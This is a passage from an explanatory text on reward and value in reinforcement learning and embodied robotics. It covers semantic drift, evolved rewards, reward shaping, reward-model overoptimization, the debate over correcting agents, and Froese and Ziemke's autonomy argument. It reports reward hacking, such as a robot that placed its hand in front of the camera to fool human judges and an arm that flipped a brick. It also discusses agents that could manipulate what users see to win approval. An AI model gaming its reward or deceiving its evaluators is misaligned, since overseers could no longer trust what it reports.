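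The agent quickly got worse at seeking light, even though the connections had changed very little. After 50 generations it avoided the light, and Di Paolo and colleagues describe it as driving around the source in a large circle.

Driving in a large circle raises the agent's average estimate because of how its sensors are angled. Only the left sensor is on when the light is between 30 and 150 degrees to the left of the agent's heading. An agent that drives anticlockwise around a light keeps it at about 90 degrees to the left, whether the circle is tight or very wide. Suppose the original agent spends half its time approaching the light, with an estimate of 0.5, and half circling it, with an estimate of 0.8. Its average estimate is then 0.65. An agent that immediately starts circling at a distance has an estimate of 0.8 throughout, because it never has to approach the light.

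Rohde and Di Paolo use the term *semantic drift* for this gradual change in which behaviour a value signal rates as successful. The signal changes the agent's behaviour, the new behaviour changes what the signal corresponds to, and the signal then pushes the behaviour further in the wrong direction. Di Paolo and colleagues also apply the term to living bodies. A patient who takes increasing doses of a drug may come to depend on an amount that would kill most people. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that no inherited module could have assigned the drug its new value, because it became a necessity rather than a poison through a change in the patient's whole metabolism.

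In a further experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo let the estimating neuron connect to the rest of the network. In some evolved agents, light seeking depended on this neuron, but only because it inverted the signal from the right sensor and so helped to trigger left turns. A neuroscientist recording from it would see that its activity rises with success and that light seeking depends on it, which looks like good evidence for a value system. This result supports their warning about brain recordings better than the drift does.

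Rohde and Di Paolo regard an "embodied value system" as a contradiction in terms. If the value system takes part in the loop between body and world, its meaning drifts as behaviour changes. If its designers seal it off to fix its meaning, it can't supply values for situations they didn't foresee. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that a sealed-off system can work in a robot with a rigid enough set-up, but they don't see how a living body, whose material is always changing, could keep one part from changing.

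### Re-estimating value against a fixed reward

One agent's failure doesn't show that every embodied value system will fail. Di Paolo and colleagues claim only that such systems are "not guaranteed to work" without further assumptions, and they call the deterioration "hardly surprising". The second test also changed two things at once. It prevented the estimate from adjusting to new behaviour, and it stopped counting the agent's real distance from the light in the score, so nothing in the selection process depended on where the light was.

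Actor-critic learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, keeps both. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* learns a value function for the actor's current behaviour. A fixed reward function supplies the standard. After every step, the critic calculates an error:

$$\delta = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

This is the same comparison as the laundry robot's advantage, but over a single step. If the error is negative, the critic lowers its estimate and the actor becomes less likely to repeat the action.

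Suppose such a learner starts with the frozen agent's estimate that "left sensor only" is worth 0.8, and earns a reward only for getting closer to the light. It begins to drive in a wide circle. The reward is 0, the next situation looks the same as the last, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. If the critic corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error at each step, the estimate shrinks by 1% per step and falls below 0.3 within 100 steps, so the learner soon stops favoring the wide circle.

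The correction requires a reward that registers real progress, and two on-off light sensors can't provide one. The robot would need another instrument, such as a contact switch on the lamp. The switch closes when the robot touches the lamp, whichever way the robot drives, so a new driving style doesn't alter what its signal means. The left sensor's connection with success, in contrast, existed only because of one driving style. Semantic drift threatens signals of the latter sort. Rohde and Di Paolo's experiment shows that an estimate which is accurate for one way of behaving can be a disastrous standard for changing that behaviour, but it doesn't test a reward whose link to success is independent of behaviour. (Such a reward can still be the wrong one, and hard training against a learned reward model can exploit the model's errors in a way that resembles the wide circle.)

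Another of their results suggests that keeping an estimate up to date is difficult. They took agents that were already good at finding lights and evolved the ability to estimate success, while still scoring them partly on their real distance from the light. Agents whose movement was frozen did better on average at both tasks than agents whose movement could keep evolving. The researchers had expected the opposite, because evolving movement could adapt to make estimation easier. But when movement kept evolving, good solutions repeatedly appeared and then deteriorated, because small changes in movement upset the estimate. The estimate didn't steer these agents, so the result doesn't show how well agents can learn from an estimate that keeps changing.

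### Evaluations that evolve to guide learning

The light seeker's estimate evolved to describe how well the agent was doing, and no agent's survival had depended on learning from it. Selection acts differently on an evaluation that evolves while agents learn from it. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated a world of creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One chose its actions and changed through learning, while the other rated its situation and stayed fixed for life. If the rating rose from one step to the next, the creature became more likely to repeat the action it had just taken.

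The light seeker failed with this same arrangement, a frozen evaluator and changing behaviour. Yet populations that combined evolution with learning did better than populations with only one of the two. A creature whose ratings taught it to circle its food at a distance would starve, and its ratings would disappear with it. Evidently, a frozen evaluator does not by itself cause failure if selection keeps acting on the behaviour it teaches.

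Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a general theory. They distinguish the *fitness function*, which scores a whole lifetime, from the reward function that drives learning during that lifetime. The agent never receives its fitness score. For a given learning agent and a range of environments, the *optimal reward function* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

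$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,[\,F(h_{r,E})\,]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn from the range, $h_{r,E}$ is the history of an agent that learns in $E$ from reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. Singh and colleagues say that Ackley and Littman evolved the equivalent of learned values directly, whereas their own method searches only for the reward and leaves each agent to learn the value function.

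Their first experiment takes place on a grid of 36 squares with internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ between environments. An agent gains a point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry, and eating keeps hunger away for a single step. Water contributes no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

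| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The obvious reward function, which gives a positive reward when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalized a hungry agent for being thirsty. The size of the penalty mattered, and the best was 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. Some reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so heavily that agents drank far more than they needed and ate too little. With a good reward function, each agent learned the route between food and water in its own environment.

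In the second experiment, the environment contained two boxes. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could earn fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open, instead of the usual −0.05. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could eat the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn how to get food from the boxes.

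These experiments partly answer Rutkowska's charge of buck passing. They give a procedure by which a value scheme could arise, and the resulting schemes need not describe the task, since nobody specified in advance that thirst or boxes mattered. A fixed reward also guided behaviour from near-random wandering to skilled foraging without semantic drift. But the worlds are tiny, and Singh and colleagues searched the candidates exhaustively instead of evolving them, chose which features a reward could depend on, and supplied a ready-made signal for thirst.

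Rohde and Di Paolo's point about novelty still holds. The reward for opening boxes is useful because boxes contain food in nearly every life. If the boxes were always empty, the agent would keep opening them until it died, because nothing it learned could change the reward. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) addresses this limitation with an algorithm that updates the rewards as agents learn, and tests it in a simplified simulated ecosystem.

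Evolving a reward, like evolving a controller, still requires a person to define the score. Singh and colleagues gave one point for each step without hunger, and Ackley and Littman set the conditions for survival in their world. A roboticist who wanted to evolve a reward for a household robot would likewise have to specify what makes one lifetime of housework better than another.

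## The limits of hand-written reward functions

Most roboticists who train a robot by reinforcement learning write its reward function themselves, as a short program. They use the program to specify the task, and the robot learns whatever behavior scores well under it. A designer can know exactly what a robot should do and still fail to write a program that rewards that behavior.

### A reward for walking

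Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to follow commands such as "forward at one metre per second". The reward in their published code, legged_gym, is a weighted sum with these default terms:

| What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the commanded speed over the ground | 1.0 |
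| Closeness to the commanded turning speed | 0.5 |
| Time a foot spends in the air before landing, minus half a second | 1.0 |
| Up-and-down speed of the body, squared | −2.0 |
| Speed of rolling and pitching, squared | −0.05 |
| Collisions of body parts that should not touch anything | −1.0 |
| Change in the motor commands since the last step, squared | −0.01 |
| Motor torques, squared | −0.00001 |
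| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 |

Closeness is $e^{-x^2/0.25}$, where $x$ is the error in speed. If the command is one metre per second, a robot that stands still scores 0.02 on the first term, one that moves at half the commanded speed scores 0.37, and one that moves at 0.8 metres per second scores 0.85. A body that bounces at half a metre per second loses 0.5, half the score for matching the commanded speed exactly.

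Only the first two terms concern the command. The others describe how the designers want the robot to walk, since it could also keep to the right speed by hopping or by shaking its motors violently. Some weights are tiny mainly because of the units. Twelve motors at 20 newton-metres each give a sum of squares of 4,800, which lowers the reward by only 0.048. Bouncing is weighted 40 times as heavily as rolling, but no principle sets that ratio. Designers usually find these weights by training a robot, watching it and adjusting them.

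The penalties could also make falling over immediately the robot's best option. The robot moves badly at first, so its total reward would often be negative, and a fall ends the run and stops the losses. To prevent this, the code by default raises any negative total to zero.

### Hints that mislead

A designer could avoid all these weights by rewarding only success, which is called a *sparse reward*. A sparse reward is harder to get wrong, but the robot learns slowly from it. Suppose a robot must make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. Random attempts will succeed about once in a million, and until the first success every attempt earns the same reward, so the robot has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for partial progress, a practice called *reward shaping*.

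In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it collected the reward on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other.

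*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small numerical example. A bicycle stands at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives a reward of 100. If a bonus of 3 is added for each move toward the fourth position, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If future rewards are not discounted, it can gain more by repeating this for long enough than by going to the goal.

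Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999. Their method gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and pays a bonus for each step equal to the change in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the example, the four positions can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2, the same as without a bonus.

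The same holds for any closed loop. If the bicycle goes from A to B to C and back to A without discounting, its bonuses are

$$[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C) - \Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A) - \Phi(C)] = 0$$

The discounted bonuses over $n$ steps add up to $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so the agent can't increase it by choosing a different route.

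The theorem states that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best. Klassen's proof shows that the bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so their ranking stays the same. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, traces a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't provide a good potential. The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, which is what the agent is trying to learn. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate instead. Moves in their grid world succeeded about 80% of the time, so they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of the value function as the potential and updates it as the agent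 learns.

Most successful robots have learned from hints without this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. The paper compares the two kinds of hint on a simulated running humanoid. Potential-based hints, which have the guarantee, sped up learning only slightly, but they were much less sensitive to changes in their weights, which makes them easier to tune. A more important limit than the small speedup is that the guarantee preserves the best policy for the original reward even if that reward is wrong.

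### High scores without the task

A reward is wrong when a robot can score well without doing what its designer intended. A 2017 post from OpenAI, *Learning from Human Preferences*, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

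*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated arm to stack a red toy brick on another brick. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The underside is high when the brick is stacked, but also when it lies upside down on the table, and the arm learned to flip the brick over.

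The brick reward measured the wrong thing, while the people watching the grasping robot wanted the right thing but misjudged what they saw. The designers noticed both mistakes because they were visible and the tasks were small. A household task has far more ways to go wrong. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes Michael Littman and colleagues on the difficulty of putting a "meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". A reward that leaves out the wall gives the robot no incentive to avoid scuffing it, but if the penalty is too high, the robot may not carry a chair through a doorway at all.

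Asking people to give the rewards as they watch doesn't remove the problem. Abel and colleagues cite evidence that such rewards tend to depend on the learner's overall behavior. A trainer might praise a robot for touching a cup early in training and later scold it for touching the cup without picking it up. A reward function that depends only on the touch can't represent both reactions.

### Tasks that no reward captures

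Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable *Markov* reward function, meaning one that depends on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid may go north, south, east or west, as long as it always keeps to the same direction. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

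An example with two choices makes the reason easier to see. Suppose a robot shuttles between doors A and B and can pass each on the left or the right. Its owner wants it to use opposite sides at the two doors but doesn't mind which side it uses at which door. Let $r(A,L)$ be the reward for passing door A on the left, and so on. The two acceptable policies earn $r(A,L) + r(B,R)$ and $r(A,R) + r(B,L)$ per round. The two unacceptable ones earn $r(A,L) + r(B,L)$ and $r(A,R) + r(B,R)$. Each pair of policies earns the sum of the same four rewards, so the two totals are equal. If each acceptable policy earns 10, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so at least one must earn 10 or more.

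Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and checking whether a reward function could make exactly those policies best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward function. The share of sets with a suitable reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also found efficient algorithms that construct a reward function when one exists and report when none does.

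They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which homes a robot will work in may therefore be unable to write its reward, even for a task that would be easy to specify in any one home.

The door problem disappears if the robot remembers which side it used last. The state then includes that memory, and the designer can simply reward a change of side. So the impossibility depends on what the state records. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask the more general question of what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to express them. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express the ranking exactly when it meets five conditions:

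- *Completeness*: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing both options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't reverse their order.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal indifference*: putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

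When all five hold, the worth $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the usual sum of reward and discounted future value, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The door task breaks the fifth condition. The owner prefers a right turn at B after a left turn at A, but a left turn at B after a right turn at A, and multiplying by a positive factor cannot reverse a preference.

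Safety limits can break the third. Suppose a self-driving taxi should save as much time as possible while braking hard no more than once per trip on average. A fast route saves 10 minutes with two hard stops, and a slow route saves 4 minutes with none. The slow route is better because the fast one breaks the limit. Now let the taxi toss a coin each day between its chosen route and a third route with no hard stops and no time saved. The fast mixture saves 5 minutes with one hard stop on average, which is allowed, while the slow mixture saves 2 minutes. The order has reversed, so no single reward captures the rule. (Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a more abstract example.)

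A designer can respond by replacing the single reward number with several. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such a reward can mark out any chosen set of deterministic policies, meaning policies without random choices. Bowling and colleagues reply that a reward with this extra power violates at least one of their conditions. Whether that is a defect depends on the rule. For example, a passenger who wants a firm limit on hard braking may care more about the limit than about the independence condition.

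For most robot tasks, these results matter less than the flipped-brick example, where a suitable Markov reward for stacking existed but the designers wrote a different one. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for turning preferences into a reward, but it requires a consistent ranking of everything that could happen, and nobody has such a ranking for a kitchen.

### Letting models write or learn the reward

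One alternative is to have a language model write the reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model wrote several candidate reward programs, and the system trained a robot with each one. It then returned the results to the model, which revised the best candidate. Across 29 environments, the resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. But as with evolved rewards, people still had to define success, by writing the score that the system used to decide which robot had done best.

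Other methods learn the definition of success from examples. In *Concept2Robot* (2020), Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues trained a network on videos of people handling objects, and then used its judgement of what a video shows as the reward for a simulated robot arm. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A *reward model*, a network that predicts reward, learned to fit their answers through the formula

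$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the first clip's total is higher by 2, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip.

A learned reward can fit all the examples and still be wrong. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Suppose a driver always takes the motorway. The driver may like speed or dislike villages, and recordings of the trips fit both explanations, but the two preferences could lead to different routes if the motorway closed.

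Hard training makes these errors worse, because the agent searches for whatever the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their experiments used language models, with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, generated many answers and kept the one that a smaller model rated highest. As they chose from more answers, the smaller model's rating kept rising, but the judge's score followed roughly

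$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the original model's usual output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The true score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Up to that point, selecting harder gives better answers, and beyond it the extra selection mostly finds the smaller model's mistakes. The usual defence is to penalise an agent for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits both the exploitation and the improvement.

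### Learning from attempts at real tasks

The laundry and espresso robot of Amin and colleagues uses a reward that is almost as simple as possible. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the reward for a step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{on the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{on every other step} \end{cases}$$

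The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ has to be large for the same reason that the walking robot's code cuts off negative totals. Without it, a robot that ruined a shirt after 20 steps would lose about 20 points and so score higher than one that folded it properly in 100 steps and lost about 100.

The robot learns the rest through repeated rounds of practice, evaluation and retraining, a method that Amin and colleagues call RECAP. The value network assigns probabilities to 201 possible values of the remaining reward, and its prediction is the average of those values, weighted by probability. The system marks an action as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and marks every human correction as good without checking its advantage. The main model receives this mark as an extra input during training. When the robot next works, the model always receives the "good" mark, so it produces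 the kind of action that was marked good in training.

Suppose the value network predicts that a half-folded shirt will take another 60 steps. Ten steps later, after a clean fold, it predicts 45 more. The advantage, before scaling, is −10 − 45 + 60 = 5. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the prediction had risen to 75 steps, the advantage would be −10 − 75 + 60 = −25. The lost time already lowers the advantage, so nobody has to write a separate penalty for dropping sleeves.

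Two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections, raised the number of T-shirts and shorts the robot folded successfully per hour by about 50%. Box assembly, with 960 attempts per round, slowed after the first round but reached twice its original rate after the second. To test whether the method could remove a particular fault, the researchers laid out a shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

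The collar test is good evidence that people can correct a robot's standard by changing what they count as success, though they have to notice the collar first. The method also depends on people to label attempts, step in and reset the scene. It explores little, relying on random variation and corrections to find better ways of working. Success rates were above 90% on all the main tasks except the mixed laundry, and most box assembly failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

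Amin and colleagues limit over-optimisation by keeping the new policy close to the behaviour in the data and by restarting both networks from their original pre-trained versions in every round, which they found useful for avoiding drift. They also warn that pushing the policy too strongly toward actions marked as good can lead to extreme, aggressive movements. Two rounds of training are too few to show what would happen if a robot trained against its value network for much longer.

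Later research has varied the source of the advantage. *PF-RL* (2026) lists three sources: a learned value function, comparison within a group of attempts, and human preferences between pairs. Group comparison, which *ExToken* (2026) also describes, needs no value network. If a robot tries the same task four times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.5, so the successes count as better than expected and the failures as worse. *WCM* (2026) instead proposes a "world critic model" for evaluation. Physical Intelligence followed $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ with $\pi_{0.7}$ in April 2026.

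### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton propose *grounded* rewards, which come from the effects of the agent's actions. People can still supply these rewards if they respond to the result, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of rating the recipe on paper.

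Training an agent to optimize a single measurement would not produce a useful general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns from these measurements all day. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the network uses this feedback to correct which measurements count.

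Grounding removes one source of error, but it doesn't guarantee that the measurement matches the goal. A person's resting heart rate can fall because they are fitter or because they have started taking medication that slows the heart. Similarly, the underside of the red brick really was high off the table. The proposal therefore relies on its second part, correction by the user. Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent rewarded for making paperclips. They argue that signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources, much as people revise the targets they set one another when someone games them. They accept that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

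In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them care about human welfare. Byrnes calls the usual practice of training an agent, watching it misbehave and changing its reward the "agent debugging loop", and expects it eventually to fail catastrophically. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that specification failures will become common again because reward functions are written in code, not ordinary language. He also warns of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. For example, a robot rewarded for tidy rooms might learn to value empty floors, and nobody would know until it tried to remove a child sleeping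 on one.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether correction keeps working as agents become more capable. The collar test supports Silver and Sutton for today's robots, which can neither anticipate a change in their reward nor prevent it. But once the user's satisfaction affects the reward, the agent has a reason to influence the user. It could earn approval by doing the task well or by controlling what the user sees, as the robot with its hand in front of the camera did in a crude way. That robot hadn't planned to deceive anyone, and its trainers caught it easily. Silver and Sutton don't explain how users would catch an agent that was better at controlling what they see, so Byrnes's objection stands. He leaves open the possibility of a good reward function. In his view, the parts of the human brain's reward function that matter for this question are not hugely complicated, and people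 at least sometimes end up with good values.

### A wrong reward and an indifferent agent

In all these cases, the reward for a particular task is wrong, too slow to learn from or impossible to write. Each problem could in principle be solved for a given robot with better measurements, more memory in the state, more careful labels or closer supervision.

Even a perfect hand-written reward would face a different objection, that the agent's standard comes from the person who wrote it. Suppose the reward led the laundry robot to fold every shirt as its owner wished, without ever scuffing a wall or disturbing the sleeping cat. The robot would behave the same way whether or not the shirts or the cat mattered to it. Rafiee and Sutton accept that an agent's criteria are less rigidly fixed in advance when it can generate its own rewards or discover its own goals, but they say that no such method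 has yet produced a standard that arises from the agent's own organisation. For an engineer who wants folded shirts, this may not be a fault. It is a fault only if an agent needs concerns of its own, which is a claim about what agents are, not about how well people write rewards.

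## Whether supplied values can be the agent's own

Froese and Ziemke accept that an engineer may have no reason to care whether anything matters to a robot. They want robots that help to explain animals, and things do matter to animals. Their argument that a designer can't achieve this by supplying values has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can behave as if it has a goal when the goal belongs only to its designer or an observer.
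2. Adding a value signal makes the path from the system's sensors to its motors more complicated, but doesn't make the designer's goal the system's own.
3. Things matter to a system itself only if it has something at stake, which means that its existence depends on what it does.
4. A robot with supplied values goes on existing whether or not it does anything.
5. So supplied values don't give a robot concerns of its own.

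The conclusion covers only values added to a conventional robot. It leaves open whether someone could build a machine with a stake in its own existence.

### The thermostat, the thirsty robot and the torpedo

The thermostat illustrates the first premise because its target temperature is a person's goal. Froese and Ziemke call such a purpose *extrinsic* because it comes from outside the system, and call a purpose *intrinsic* if the system generates it itself.

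Froese and Ziemke illustrate the second premise with a robot described by the cognitive scientist Domenico Parisi, which has two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. These inputs influence what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think it is at best a metaphor to say that it drinks because it wants to stop being thirsty. If a programmer renamed the inputs "fuel" and "coolant", the robot would behave as before. Dreyfus, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, had objected that adding the fact "water is good" to a symbolic program gives it one more fact that someone still has to interpret. Froese and Ziemke extend this objection to Parisi's inputs, arguing that someone also has to interpret a number labelled "thirst".

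The third premise comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who criticised attempts to explain animal purpose by feedback alone. A homing torpedo senses its target, detects that it is off course and steers back. Jonas asked whether anything in the torpedo could be the owner of this purpose. He thought that an animal has a centre of concern between its senses and its movements, while the torpedo has only a connection. (A torpedo that does its job perfectly also blows itself up, and nobody thinks this is bad for the torpedo.)

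Jonas traced the difference to how machines and organisms exist. A machine exists whether or not it is running. An organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". It constantly replaces its matter, so it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it dies if the supply of new matter stops. Jonas called this combination of independence and need *needful freedom*. A system is *precarious* if it falls apart when it stops acting to maintain itself, and Jonas held that only precarious beings have anything to be concerned about.

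Froese and Ziemke's point in the fourth premise is that a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, and someone can charge it a year later. A laundry robot that drives down the stairs may never work again, but ordinary objects such as vases can break in the same way.

Dormant life is an awkward case for this contrast. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years with their metabolism nearly stopped, and some develop normally after thawing. A defender of Jonas could reply that nothing matters to an embryo while it is frozen. But then being able to stop and restart doesn't prevent a thing from having concerns while it is running, whether it is an embryo or a robot. The better reply is that a living body rebuilds itself when it is active, while a running robot only wears out.

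### Two requirements for having something at stake

Froese and Ziemke turn this idea into a requirement they call *constitutive autonomy*, a system's capacity to generate and maintain its own identity. A system has this capacity when its processes depend on one another to keep going and together form a distinct unit. They take the concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose standard example is a single cell. The cell's metabolism produces its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting away. Immanuel Kant had already noticed that the parts of a tree produce one another, in addition to serving one another as the parts of a machine do.

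A mathematical model by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart reduces this to a few reactions:

- Food molecules pass into a hollow sphere through its membrane.
- On the membrane's inner surface, pairs of food molecules combine into repair molecules, which can't pass through an intact membrane.
- Pieces of the membrane decay and leave holes.
- A repair molecule that reaches a hole turns into a new piece of membrane and closes it.

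The membrane therefore helps make the material that repairs it. If a hole grows too large, repair molecules escape through it, and the sphere may not recover.

Constitutive autonomy gives the system a standard of evaluation that nobody else has to supply, but a very crude one. Everything that doesn't destroy the system is equally good for it. By this standard, a cell with enough food for a week is no better off than one with enough for a minute.

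The second requirement, *adaptivity*, comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo and makes good and bad a matter of degree. The *viability boundary* is the edge of the range of conditions that a system can survive. A system is adaptive if, when it gets close to this boundary, it can tell whether it is drifting toward the boundary or away from it, and can act to reverse a drift toward it.

Suppose a cell can live with a sugar concentration between 2 and 10 units. If the concentration is 3 and falling, the cell is in danger, but if it is 3 and rising, the cell is recovering. A cell that only maintains itself behaves the same way in both cases, even as the concentration falls toward 2. An adaptive cell swims elsewhere when the concentration is falling and stays when it is rising. For this cell, some situations are better than others before any of them is fatal. Froese and Ziemke call this *sense-making*,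 and they argue that it requires both self-maintenance and adaptivity.

Roboticists can already build a version of adaptivity, so it would be convenient for them if adaptivity were enough. Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to drive to lights while keeping the activity of each artificial neuron within a set range. Whenever a neuron left the range, its incoming connections changed until it returned. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors. At first the robots drove away from the light, which pushed their neurons out of range. The connections changed, and some robots went back to seeking the light, although they had not been evolved to cope with swapped sensors.

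The recovery is impressive, but the experimenter chose the range. Froese and Ziemke point out that the link between steady neurons and successful driving is largely arbitrary. The neurons could become steady while the robot was still avoiding the light, much as the frozen estimate in Rohde and Di Paolo's experiment stayed high while the agent circled at a distance.

Froese and Ziemke make the same complaint about an imaginary robot that moves around on a table. Bourgine and Stewart, who came up with the example, count the robot as cognitive if it uses its sensors to avoid falling off and to avoid standing still. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that it must also stay on one half of the table. Under this rule the robot stops being cognitive the moment it crosses the middle, although the crossing makes no difference to the robot and matters only to the person who made the rule.

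| System | Does it produce and maintain itself? | Does it correct a drift toward its limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Di Paolo's light-seeking robot | No | Yes, but the experimenter set the limits |
| Bourgine and Stewart's sphere | Yes, in a model | No |
| A typical living cell | Yes | Yes |

In 2009, Froese and Ziemke knew of no artificial system that met both requirements with limits of its own making, and Rafiee and Sutton considered this still true in 2026. Researchers in the enactive tradition disagree about whether a computer model of a self-maintaining system is itself self-maintaining or only describes one, as a model of a storm describes rain.

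The two requirements are meant to be necessary, not sufficient. Froese and Ziemke expect to add others as the theory expands to cover emotion, goals and social life, so a machine that met both might still lack concerns. They also admit that precarious existence doesn't logically entail a meaningful point of view. For example, linking the two doesn't explain why there is any experience at all. They ask readers to judge the link by how well it makes sense of living things as a whole.

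Froese and Ziemke's argument depends on the premise that things can matter only to an agent whose body is precarious. A coherent account of how precariousness makes things matter gives this premise only modest support, because it doesn't exclude other explanations. A woman whose body no longer needed food, repair or protection could surely still care about her daughter. Froese and Ziemke might answer that her care developed while her body was precarious. But this answer appeals to her history, and their definition of autonomy is supposed to apply without reference to history.

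### Whether origin decides ownership

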